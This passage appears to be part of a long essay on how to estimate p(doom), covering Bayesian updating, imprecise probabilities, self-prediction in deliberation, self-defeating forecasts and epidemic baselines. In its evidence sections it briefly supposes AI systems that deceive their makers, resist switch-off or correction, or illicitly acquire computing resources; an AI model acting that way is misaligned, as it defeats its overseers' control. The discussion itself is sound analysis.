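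Deutsch has a stronger case if the claim is that such forecasts are unreliable. The beginner can rely on the results of millions of chess games, but nobody has watched other civilisations try to invent their way out of trouble. Even experts may not know how close a solution is. Andrew Wiles was as well placed as anyone to estimate his chances of repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet he had almost given up on the morning of 19 September 1994, when he had the idea that completed it.

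Deutsch also thinks that attempts to know the unknowable are biased towards bad outcomes. *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a LessWrong post about one of his talks, asks how anyone could know the direction of the bias if the truth is unknowable. People can see today's problems but not tomorrow's solutions, which might explain a bias towards bad outcomes, but they can't see tomorrow's problems either. Zender recalls that in 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought his colleagues had already discovered the most important laws of physics. The discoveries that proved him wrong made both nuclear medicine and nuclear weapons possible.

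A summary of a 2015 debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, describes Rees as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. If people are more likely to fail to use a solution than to fail to find one, the unpredictability of science is a weaker objection to his estimate.

The worked example can include future ideas as one more unknown. Let r be the probability that someone invents a method that removes the danger completely, whether or not the policy passes. The overall risk becomes (1 − r) × 16.4%. If we can say only that r is between 0 and 0.5, the risk is between 8.2% and 16.4%. Someone who leaves r out because she can't describe the invention is still making a forecast, because her calculation assumes that r is zero.

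### Evidence that fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a LessWrong post, accepts that probabilities are degrees of belief but argues that no single p(doom) is justified. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure after accounting for the evidence. It argues that p(doom) is not canonical and that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't make it so.

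The argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a person's belief in one theory as against another:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose two experts accept the table in the worked example except for the probability of high danger. The pessimist gives high danger 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and the optimist gives it 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. The pessimist's figure for D is then 26.5%, and the optimist's is 6.3%.

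Now suppose they make ten independent observations, each twice as probable if the danger is high as if it is low. The combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Both experts become nearly certain that the danger is high, and their figures for D rise to 29.0% and 28.8%. Their original opinions now hardly matter, and statisticians say that the priors have washed out. But if every observation is equally probable whether the danger is high or low, the likelihood ratio stays at 1, and the experts will disagree as much as before however many observations they make.

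The post argues that a theory that AI will destroy humanity and a theory that it won't can both account for everything that has happened so far. It even claims that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't provide enough evidence to outweigh the priors.

It also argues that simplicity can't decide which prior is right. One common rule halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) needed to write the theory down. But the length depends on the language. A story in which AI deceives its makers may be short in one set of concepts and long in another, and a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The disagreement is limited, because translating from one language to the other adds at most a fixed number of bits. It also can't exceed the gap between the theories' own probabilities, which is 25.2 percentage points in the worked example (29% minus 3.8%). So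 even if the argument works, it leaves a range of possible values. Economists call a quantity "partially identified" when the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

The weak point is the premise that both theories fit the evidence equally well. Two theories can be compatible with an event and still give it different probabilities. If one gives it 90% and the other 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and ten independent events of this kind would change the odds between the theories by a factor of more than 350. In the worked example, the policy is seven times as likely to pass if the danger is high as if it is low. The pessimist and the optimist move closer together whether or not it passes. If it passes, the pessimist's credence in high danger rises from 90% to 98% and the optimist's rises from 10% to 44%. If it fails, they fall to 75% and 4%.

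Real theories about AI also lead to different predictions about what people will see before any catastrophe. A system that resists being switched off should surprise someone who thinks of AI as a tool without goals of its own more than it surprises someone who expects AI to seek power. Cosmos Institute objects to p(doom) but lists questions researchers can test, such as whether particular kinds of training produce deceptive behaviour and whether systems above some level of ability resist correction.

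A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* objected that people who argue about doom rely on theories of algorithms, economics and politics, and that there is plenty of evidence about all three. The reply was that if two theories predict the past equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. This is true, but whether the competing theories do so is the point in dispute. Adjusting a theory to fit a result afterwards doesn't justify giving it equal credit. A theory that left room for either result gave the actual one less probability than a theory that firmly predicted it.

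Years of survival are weaker evidence than experiments. If the probability of catastrophe is 5% a year under one theory and 0.1% under another, ten safe years multiply the odds in favour of the alarming theory by about 0.6. (Some writers think survival can mislead us, because nobody would be around to record a history that ended in extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that this biases estimates from the historical record.) But if the danger under the alarming theory begins only when superintelligence arrives, safe years before then are just as likely under that theory as under the reassuring one, and the post is right that survival is no evidence about which theory is true.

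The post also expects disagreement to last because people may draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If an AI system discovers a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting harder to control, and another that governments will now recognize the danger and regulate AI. The post models the disagreement as a gap that some observations widen and others narrow. Suppose the gap is ten steps wide and each observation changes it by one step. If 40% of observations widen it, agreement will take 50 observations on average. If more than half do, the two people may never agree. The post doesn't estimate the real proportion, though, which is unlikely to stay fixed. The person who expects regulation has made a forecast that both people will be able to check a few years later.

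As a remedy, it proposes that people with rival theories agree in advance on an observable event that would come before catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One suggested event is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources by itself. This is good advice, but it can work only if the rival theories give that event different probabilities, so the premise can't be true of everything observable before catastrophe. It is still plausible that the evidence available in 2026 doesn't separate the theories well enough to bring reasonable people to the same p(doom).

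### What "permanent" requires

The post also argues that definitions such as "permanent loss of humanity's potential" make the probability impossible to pin down. A loss is permanent if humanity never recovers from it, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that. Suppose someone estimates the risk by simulating many futures and counting the disasters. Her program has to stop each simulation before labeling it, and it will label some losses permanent even though people would have recovered a century after the simulation stopped. The post proves, under its assumptions, that removing such errors takes information that no computation can provide, roughly one more bit each time the program halves its error. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop.

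Events involving "never" can still have probabilities. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a game that she wins two-thirds of the time. The probability that she never goes broke is 1/2, although no record of her bets, however long, could confirm that she never will. We can calculate this probability without labelling individual futures because we know the odds of each bet. Nobody knows the corresponding odds for civilisations because the evidence is weak, which is an ordinary problem in estimating probabilities.

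The problem also hardly affects extinction, which a finite history can show well enough for practical purposes. It mainly concerns the other half of D, permanent loss of human control. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers extinction a useful concept but thinks it leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad. One way to include them is to define a catastrophe by how much it lowers the expected value of the future. People could then judge whether a catastrophe has happened without waiting forever, but the answer would depend on probabilities that are open to dispute.

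A cruder solution is to replace "permanent" with a fixed period, such as a thousand years. If humanity would later recover from 5% of the losses that lasted that long, a 16.4% probability of a thousand-year loss would overstate the probability of a permanent loss by at most 0.8 percentage points. That error is much smaller than the 20.2-point gap between the two experts' estimates of 6.3% and 26.5%.

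### Using a range of probabilities

All four arguments can justify doubts about a single figure without showing that all figures are equally good. Imprecise probability is the usual way to represent this. Someone who can't justify one probability for high danger uses a range, say 0.1 to 0.9, and repeats the calculations for every value in it. If bets on catastrophe were practical, she would buy a ticket paying $100 if D occurs for less than the lowest resulting figure, sell one for more than the highest, and decline to trade at prices in between. Cosmos Institute objects that Bayesian probability requires precise credences, but this version of it doesn't.

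If p is the probability of high danger, the overall risk in the worked example is 29% × p + 3.8% × (1 − p). The same method gives the risks with and without the policy.

| Probability of high danger | Overall risk | Risk if someone puts the policy in place | Risk if someone keeps it from being in place | Reduction from the policy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 4.8 |
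| 0.5 | 16.4% | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 26.5% | 18.2% | 45.4% | 27.2 |

The overall risk could be anywhere from 6.3% to 26.5%, but the policy lowers it at every value of p. A legislator who cares only about preventing catastrophe should therefore vote for the policy even if she doesn't know which value of p is right.

She could miss this by comparing the ranges as a whole. The risk runs from 3.8% to 18.2% with the policy and from 8.6% to 45.4% without it. The overlap doesn't mean that the policy could make things worse, because the 18.2% assumes that the danger is probably high and the 8.6% assumes that it is probably low. The policy can't change how dangerous AI is, so she should compare figures from the same row.

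Nick Bostrom takes a similar approach in a recent paper on when to build superintelligence. As *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* notes, he works out the best timing for values of p(doom) from 1% to 99%, without claiming to know p(doom) itself.

The range itself also needs a justification. Nobody has shown that it should start at 0.1 rather than 0.05, and a critic could say that two arbitrary numbers have replaced one. The more modest-looking range from 0 to 1 would make learning impossible, because it includes the views of people so certain that the danger is low, or high, that no evidence would change their minds. The range would therefore stay at 0 to 1 whatever evidence came in.

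### When a range doesn't settle the choice

The policy is the better choice at every value of p because the table assumes that it helps whether the danger is high or low. Other policies may help in one case and do harm in the other. Suppose a different measure also cuts the risk from 50% to 20% if the danger is high, but raises it from 4% to 10% if the danger is low, perhaps because it moves research to secret laboratories. This measure lowers the overall risk only if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. Someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 can't tell whether it would do more good than harm.

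A policy's burdens can have the same effect. Suppose the legislator thinks the burdens of the original policy are as bad as a 10-point increase in the risk of catastrophe. The policy reduces the risk by 2 + 28p percentage points, so it is worth having only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. If its burdens were equivalent to 3 points, she should vote for it at any value of p in her range, and if they were equivalent to 30 points, she should vote against it. If they were equivalent to between 4.8 and 27.2 points, her range would not determine how she should vote.

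She then needs some other rule, such as choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. In the worst case, p = 0.9, the policy leaves a risk of 18.2% plus burdens equivalent to 10 points, for a total of 28.2, compared with 45.4 without it. Under this rule, she should vote for the policy. Price's principle also supports voting for it. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it.

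Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should justify any restriction of people's freedom to those who must live with it, and should adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". At p = 0.1, the policy removes 4.8 points of risk at a cost equivalent to 10 points, so it fails their test. They would also reject restrictions on AI development because they expect these to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

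Price would vote for the policy and Narayanan and Kapoor would vote against it, although they could agree on every figure in the table. Better evidence could still settle the matter if it moved the whole range to one side of 29%, even without reducing the range to a single number. A warning sign that is seven times as probable when the danger is high as when it is low would be enough, because it would raise a range of 10% to 90% to one of 44% to 98%.

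## Whether people who can change an outcome can assign it a probability

In the worked example, the overall figure of 16.4% includes a 40% probability that society will adopt the safety policy. An onlooker can estimate that probability much as she would estimate the chance of rain. But the people who make the decision can still choose either way, whatever probability they state. Some philosophers conclude from this that people can't assign a probability to a choice while they are making it. If they are right, and if humanity will decide whether AI destroys it, humanity might be unable to assign a value to p(doom).

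Publishing an estimate raises a different difficulty, because readers may change their plans in ways that make the estimate wrong.

### The case against predicting your own choice

Suppose a woman is choosing between red and white wine at dinner. Her husband, who has watched her order for years, puts the probability that she will have red at 0.7. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that she can't assign a probability to her own choice while she is making it. Isaac Levi, another philosopher, defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi objected only to her assigning probabilities to the options she is choosing between now. He had no objection to her husband's forecast, or to her own forecast of what she will drink next week.

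One of Spohn's arguments depends on the premise that credences are betting rates. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs it with numbers like these. A woman is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth $4 more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She should buy it and order red, because the $5 profit is more than the $4 she loses by giving up white. If the ticket costs $4 and pays $6, the profit is only $2, so she should refuse it and order white. Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize, so a betting rate above two-thirds would lead her to buy both, and a lower one would lead her to refuse both. Her willingness to bet depends on the profit rather than the odds, so she has no betting rate for ordering red and, if credences are betting rates, no credence that she will.

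In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers a diner who prefers white wine to red and is offered a ticket worth $100 if she orders white. She could pay any price up to $100, since she can buy the ticket, order white and collect. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, which would make her certain that she will order it. Levi also holds that if someone is certain she won't do something, it isn't one of her options. Red would then not be an option, and neither would any inferior choice in any decision, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people have credences about which option they will choose while they are deciding.

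He says that a person could have probabilities for her own acts, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in her decision. Spohn also argued that they are useless because, as in Savage's theory, people choose the act they like most, however probable it is.

### Bets that spoil the measurement

Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket on an action isn't the same as deciding to perform it. If the woman isn't sure she will order red after buying the $10 ticket, she has a reason not to buy it. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if he doubts he will change lanes. Levi answers that in his example she chooses the wine and the ticket together, so she can't have such doubts. If she considers the ticket separately, he says, she is no longer deliberating about the wine.

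Even if Levi wins that exchange, his betting argument works only if credences are the same as betting rates. Rabinowicz rejects that premise, and so does Hájek (2016) in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Hájek is highly confident each night that he will fall asleep. If he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself pounding his pillow at 5 a.m. The bet changes the credence it was meant to measure, but he had a credence before anyone offered the bet. A bet on which wine someone will order also changes the credence it was meant to measure.

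Credences about one's own choices may also be useful. Rabinowicz points out that they can save time, since someone who almost never orders dessert wine needn't study the list. They can also affect which option is best. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man has to spend the night in one of two cities, and he believes that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. The reverse happens when he inclines towards the other city. His trouble is hard to describe without giving him credences about what he will do.

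Hájek adds that the woman at dinner has better evidence than her husband. She knows her habits as well as he does, and she can also notice a slight inclination towards red. It would be odd if this extra evidence left her with no credence at all.

He also shows how far the gap would spread. Suppose he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. Rabinowicz gives the general rule. For an act A and any event E whose probability depends on it,

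P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

This rule connects the debate to p(doom). Imagine a president who decides alone whether to impose the safety policy and learns nothing about the danger from her own decision. She accepts that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with the policy and 27% without it. If she then says that her p(doom) is 15%, the formula commits her to a credence of (15 − 27) / (11 − 27), or 75%, that she will impose the policy. If Spohn and Levi are right, she can't have that credence while she is deciding, so she can't have a p(doom) either.

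### Knowing your own mind by making it up

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis that doesn't rely on betting. They first argue that gaps in a person's credences are normal. An arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. Similarly, a detective who was 75% confident that the butler did it, and is now thinking through new evidence, no longer has her old credence and hasn't yet reached a new one. Deliberation is also a kind of updating, so it may leave a similar gap.

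This makes the gap less alarming, but it doesn't show that choosing must produce one. To show that, Liu and Price use an idea called transparency, from the philosopher Richard Moran. When people ask themselves whether they believe it will rain, they look at the sky rather than examine their own psychology. In the same way, a hotel guest who is asked whether she will have toast answers by deciding whether to have it. If the owner also asks whether she expects to order toast today, she can only treat this as the same question. She can know what she is going to do, but she finds out by deciding, not by studying the record of her past breakfasts.

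Liu and Price concede that part of the dispute is about words. A person can remember the credence she had before she began deliberating, and some theorists describe a half-formed intention as a credence. Neither conflicts with their thesis, which rules out only a credence she reaches by treating herself as evidence while she is still deciding.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, Vavova defends a weaker claim. She borrows an example about someone who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Another would-be runner is sure to train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place through the entry lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be mistaken to think of her 30% as the second thinks of hers, because whether she keeps training is up to her.

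Vavova thinks the person deciding should still consider the record, but use it to plan. A longtime smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try without the support she needs.

This position seems the most sensible. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks there is a 70% chance that her company will skip safety tests if a rival gets ahead. Her forecast may be well founded, and it gives her a reason to let outside inspectors block a release, so that she can't give in later. But it isn't a reason to skip the tests. The decision theorist James M. Joyce, who thinks people can have credences about their own acts, still calls it fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

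### One person, a government and humanity

Even if Spohn and Levi are right, how precisely a person can state p(doom) depends on how much power she has. The president's credence in D has to lie between her figures for the two options, whatever her credence in her own choice would be, so she can say only that it is between 11% and 27%. A private citizen can be much more precise. If her choices change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points, as p(doom)'s defender in the 2026 exchange thought, her range might run from 16.40% to 16.41%, and she can call it 16.4% without predicting her own behaviour.

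Another participant in that exchange had told people that it isn't sensible to discuss a probability that depends on one's own actions. The listeners asked whether anyone really thinks one person can change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent. The participant admitted this was "a pretty good reply" and thought the best response was to point to correlations between one person's decisions and those of many others.

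The idea is that people who think alike tend to decide alike. If a researcher concludes that objecting to her employer's plans is pointless, many researchers with similar information have probably concluded the same. Another participant in the exchange argued that it is a fallacy to count only the effects a person causes, because "we" consists of many people who each say "me". On this view, a person deciding whether to act is also, in a sense, deciding as part of a group.

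Others questioned how strong these correlations are. One thought that hardly any two ways of making decisions are correlated in the required sense. Someone replied that ways of thinking with a common origin should resemble each other, as related species do. The doubter partly agreed, but still expected the correlation to weaken quickly as the differences grew.

How much one person's choice reveals about the risk of catastrophe depends on how strongly it is correlated with other people's choices. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk by 0.00001 percentage points, which adds up to 10 points. If all of them will decide as one researcher does, her choice is evidence about whether the risk will fall by the full 10 points. If her decision to act raises the expected number of others who act by only 10,000, it is evidence of a reduction of about 0.1 points. Strong correlations would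 also make it harder for her to assign a p(doom) if Spohn and Levi's thesis is right. Hájek imagines a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does. If he can't predict his own choice, he can't predict his twin's, and a researcher with a million near-twins would have the same trouble predicting all of theirs.

The researcher's decision to act may be good evidence that others will act, even if it doesn't cause them to. Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence gives her a further reason to act. It does under Jeffrey's theory of choice, but not under theories based only on what an act causes.

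A government or a leading AI company could plausibly change the risk by several percentage points, so the thesis would matter most for them. But it is also harder to believe about groups like these. Hájek notes that people often treat groups as agents that have beliefs and make decisions, and he finds the thesis especially implausible for them. Liu and Price's defence relies on a single agent who answers a question by making up her mind. In a government, the people who predict a decision can be different from the people who make it. For example, analysts can estimate whether a bill will pass while the legislature is still debating it.

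Each legislator can also predict her colleagues' votes. If she thinks her own vote has a 5% chance of deciding the matter and gives her no new evidence about the danger, her choice changes the risk by 5% of 16 percentage points, or 0.8 points. She can therefore give a fairly precise p(doom) even if she refuses to predict how she will vote.

"Humanity" is even less like a single agent, because it doesn't make decisions as a whole and nobody can choose for everyone. The critic of p(doom) in the exchange wrote that people could simply stop building machines that make them obsolete if they decided to work together. Nothing would prevent that if enough people agreed, but each person can still have a credence about what the rest will do, and therefore about D. A commenter in the exchange suggested that if AI advances quickly inside a few companies, even fewer people will have any control over the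 outcome. Most people could then state a p(doom) without this difficulty, while the few with control would need the risk under each of their options.

The critic also worried that stating such a credence, even if people can hold one, could make the outcome more likely. If a husband tells his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed and reply with 14%. He may then raise his own figure, and so on until they do divorce. Company and national leaders run a similar risk when they announce that their rivals won't slow down, because the rivals may infer that these leaders don't intend to slow down either.

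### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Predictions can also prevent what they predict. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, traces academic interest in such cases to the biblical story of Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The people there believed him and repented, and the city survived.

The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a hypothetical machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy. A new subject, Bob, defies any prediction he sees. If it gives an action a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if it gives a lower figure, he does. The machine predicts him well as long as he can't see the result, but it can't show him a correct forecast. A researcher who sees the machine show Bob a probability of 90% can be sure that he won't take the action, so the problem isn't a lack of information about Bob.

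Society could react to a forecast of catastrophe in a similar way. Suppose, in the worked example, that the vote on the safety policy depends only on a published p(doom) and not on warning signs. The result of the vote then gives no evidence of how dangerous AI is, so the risk is 11% with the policy and 27% without it. A self-consistent forecast is a published probability that is still correct after people react to it. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how they react.

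| How society reacts | Risk after a forecast of 11% | Risk after a forecast of 27% | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adopts the policy only if the forecast is at least 20% | 27% | 11% | None |
| It adopts the policy only if the forecast is below 20%, because a higher figure makes people give up | 11% | 27% | 11% and 27% |
| It adopts the policy with a probability equal to the forecast divided by 0.4 | 22.6% | 16.2% | 19.3% |

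In the first row, society behaves like Nineveh. A forecast of 20% or more leads it to adopt the policy, which cuts the risk from 27% to 11%. A lower forecast reassures people, so they do nothing and the risk stays at 27%. No forecast therefore matches the risk that results from it.

In the second row, alarm makes people more resigned, and either forecast, 11% or 27%, would be accurate if published. The forecaster therefore can't use research on AI to decide which one to publish. Her decision determines the risk, so she would do better to treat it as a choice between policies.

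In the third row, people react gradually. If the forecast is f (up to 0.4), the policy passes with probability f / 0.4 and removes 16 points of risk when it does. The risk after publication is

0.27 − 0.16 × f / 0.4 = 0.27 − 0.4f.

A self-consistent forecast must equal this risk, so f = 0.27 − 0.4f, which gives f = 0.27 / 1.4, or 19.3%. After that forecast, the policy has about a 48% chance of passing.

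### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1954, two papers challenged the idea that social scientists can't make correct public predictions because people react to them. They were Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper on election forecasts by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Both used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that some forecast will still be correct after people react to it if their reaction is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

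For a single probability, a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side shows why. A forecast is self-consistent if the two are equal, which happens where the curve meets the diagonal from 0 to 1. The curve must start on or above the diagonal at a forecast of 0 and end on or below it at a forecast of 1, because a probability can't be less than 0 or more than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. In the Nineveh case, it jumps over the diagonal at a forecast of 20%, where the resulting risk falls from 27% to 11%.

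Even with continuity, there can be more than one such forecast. Suppose people give up gradually, so that the policy is certain to pass after any forecast up to 15%, certain to fail after any forecast of 23% or more, and steadily less likely to pass in between. There are then three self-consistent forecasts, 11%, 19% and 27%. The middle one is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the risk becomes 21%. If she corrects her forecast to 21%, the risk rises to 23%, and correcting it again raises the risk to 27%, where it stays.

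A self-consistent forecast may also exist but be impractical. Suppose the chance that the policy passes rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 19% to certainty at 21%. The self-consistent forecast is then about 19.9%, but a newspaper that prints only whole percentages can't publish an accurate one. The risk is 27% if it prints 19%, 19% if it prints 20%, and 11% if it prints 21%. The forecaster would also have to know almost exactly how the public will react. Someone who knew everything about AI but nothing about politics couldn't work out either 19.9% or the 19.3% in the table.

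Economists continued to argue about how often the conditions of the 1954 result hold. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found, in a model of markets under uncertainty, that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) still argued that in most cases of self-defeating predictions about society, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

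Computer scientists now study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In a typical case, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction rule stable if it is the best rule for the data that its own use produces, which corresponds to a self-consistent forecast. They showed that a company can reach a stable rule by repeatedly retraining its model on new data, if people's reactions are mild enough and some technical conditions hold.

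The gradual reaction in the table is mild enough for repeated correction to work. If the forecaster starts at 27% and replaces each forecast with the risk that resulted from it, her forecasts go from 27% to 16.2%, 20.5%, 18.8% and 19.5%, approaching 19.3%. With the steep reaction between 19% and 21%, they alternate between 27% and 11% forever. Repeated correction makes sense for a bank with new borrowers every month, but it is much less useful to someone forecasting the effect of a single vote.

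Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable rule from the rule that performs best when its effects on people are included. In the Nineveh case, this gives the forecaster a reason to be dishonest. Suppose D is an accident that people survive, so someone can calculate her Brier score. If she publishes 20%, society adopts the policy, the risk is 11% and her expected score is 0.09² + 0.11 × 0.89, or 0.106. If she publishes anything below 20%, the risk is 27% and her expected score is at least 0.197. Lower scores are better, so she gets her best expected score by publishing 20%, even though she knows the risk will then be 11%. The earlier proof that honesty earns the best expected score assumed that a forecast doesn't affect the event.

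A later paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, claims that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions influence them. This can be true even in the Nineveh case if accuracy means being right on average and the forecaster may choose her number at random. Suppose she publishes 20% with probability 7/16 and 19.9% otherwise. The average risk is then 7/16 × 11% + 9/16 × 27%, or 20%, which is almost exactly her average forecast. But anyone who reads her number can make a better forecast, because the risk is 11% when she publishes 20% and 27% when she publishes 19.9%. An average over many such forecasts is also of little use for judging a catastrophe that can happen only once.

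### Private credences and public numbers

A person who doesn't publish her credence avoids these problems. In the Nineveh case, suppose an onlooker learns that a newspaper will print a forecast of 27%. She can infer that society will adopt the policy, so her credence in D should be 11%. If she thinks the newspaper is equally likely to print 11% or 27%, her credence should be 19%. If the newspaper printed 19%, it would be wrong, because people would do nothing and the risk would be 27%. But 19% is the correct credence for her as long as she keeps it to herself.

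The forecaster can also have a correct private credence. Once she has decided to publish 27%, she can be confident that the risk will be 11%, but announcing 11% instead would make that number false. The lack of a self-consistent forecast therefore doesn't show that the risk is unreal or that nobody can assign it a probability. It does mean there may be no single number experts ought to announce.

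When only a small circle discussed p(doom), publishing an estimate probably had little effect on the outcome. Estimates reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had over 110 million views and that panic spread online as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% while publicly backing Coxon.

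According to Axios, people in AI companies may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but the public increasingly heard it as a safety alarm. Axios compared giving the figure to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Some people thought Hubinger had made a terrible public relations mistake. Others suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing a few weeks before it was due to sell shares to the public.

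Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was about to hold a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. The timing doesn't establish that the United States was reacting like Nineveh, because Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Coxon and Hubinger also gave the public more than a number, since one had resigned and the other said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The episode shows that estimates of p(doom) now reach people who could act on them, but not whether a higher estimate makes a safety law more likely, makes people give up, or has no effect on policy.

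A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish two figures instead of one, 27% without the policy and 11% with it. Both stay correct in all three rows of the table, because there the reaction changes only whether society adopts the policy. In reality, a frightening forecast might also lead engineers to take more care, and then the risk without the policy would no longer be 27%.

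## What "without further intervention" holds fixed

A forecaster who gives one figure with a policy and another without it still has to explain what "without" means. People who estimate the risk from AI often just say "by default" or "without further intervention". Each phrase refers to a baseline, the course of action they assume when they estimate the risk. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have used baselines for much longer and have argued about them in public.

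### Projections for Ebola and COVID-19

In September 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, Meltzer and colleagues (2014) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected future cases from the trend up to late August, assuming no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour, such as safer burials. Liberia and Sierra Leone would then have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. The team thought that only two in five cases were reported, so they multiplied this figure by 2.5 to get about 1.4 million cases in total.

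By that date, the World Health Organization had counted about 19,000 cases in the two countries. That count should be compared with the projection of 550,000, since neither figure corrects for missed cases. Even that projection was nearly 30 times too high as a forecast, but Meltzer and colleagues hadn't offered it as one. They also modelled a response in which 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were less likely to infect people, and found that the epidemic would die out. Governments had just promised help, and the team wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as that help arrived.

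In March 2020, Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour" (*Impact of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to Reduce COVID-19 Mortality and Healthcare Demand*, 2020). They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of those infected would die. A week later, the government told people to stay at home. By the summer of 2022, about 200,000 people in the UK had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, many of them after vaccines had become available.

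Neither outcome refutes the projection. If a doctor tells a patient that an infection will kill him without treatment, and he takes antibiotics and lives, the doctor wasn't wrong.

Someone could use this defence for any projection, however bad, so we need to know what evidence would count against one. Researchers can test the inputs. *COVID-19 Infection Fatality Ratio* (Brazeau et al., 2020), also from Imperial College, used antibody surveys to estimate that the virus killed about 1.15% of those infected in a typical high-income country, which suggests that 0.9% was not an exaggeration. Researchers can also check the early part of a projection, before people have had much time to react. The CDC model projected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September 2014, and the official count was about 6,000.

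An error of that size grows quickly. Meltzer and colleagues found that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 145 days from 28 August to 20 January, cases would multiply by about 150 if they doubled every 20 days and by about 800 if they doubled every 15. The projected number of cases was therefore very uncertain, even though the baseline was clear.

It is much harder to find a country that followed the baseline. Sweden had no general lockdown in the spring of 2020, but Swedes travelled less and met fewer people, so its death toll doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour.

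The gap between projection and outcome doesn't measure the effect of government policy either, because both baselines also left out what people would do on their own. Onishi (2015) reported in the New York Times article *Empty Ebola Clinics in Liberia Are Seen as Misstep in U.S. Relief Effort* that nine of the 11 treatment units American soldiers built in Liberia never received an Ebola patient. Cases had already fallen by the time most of the units opened, so the units can't explain much of the difference between 550,000 cases and 19,000.

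### Emissions scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, but none included new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC declined to call any scenario more likely than another. In 2001 it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, again without probabilities.

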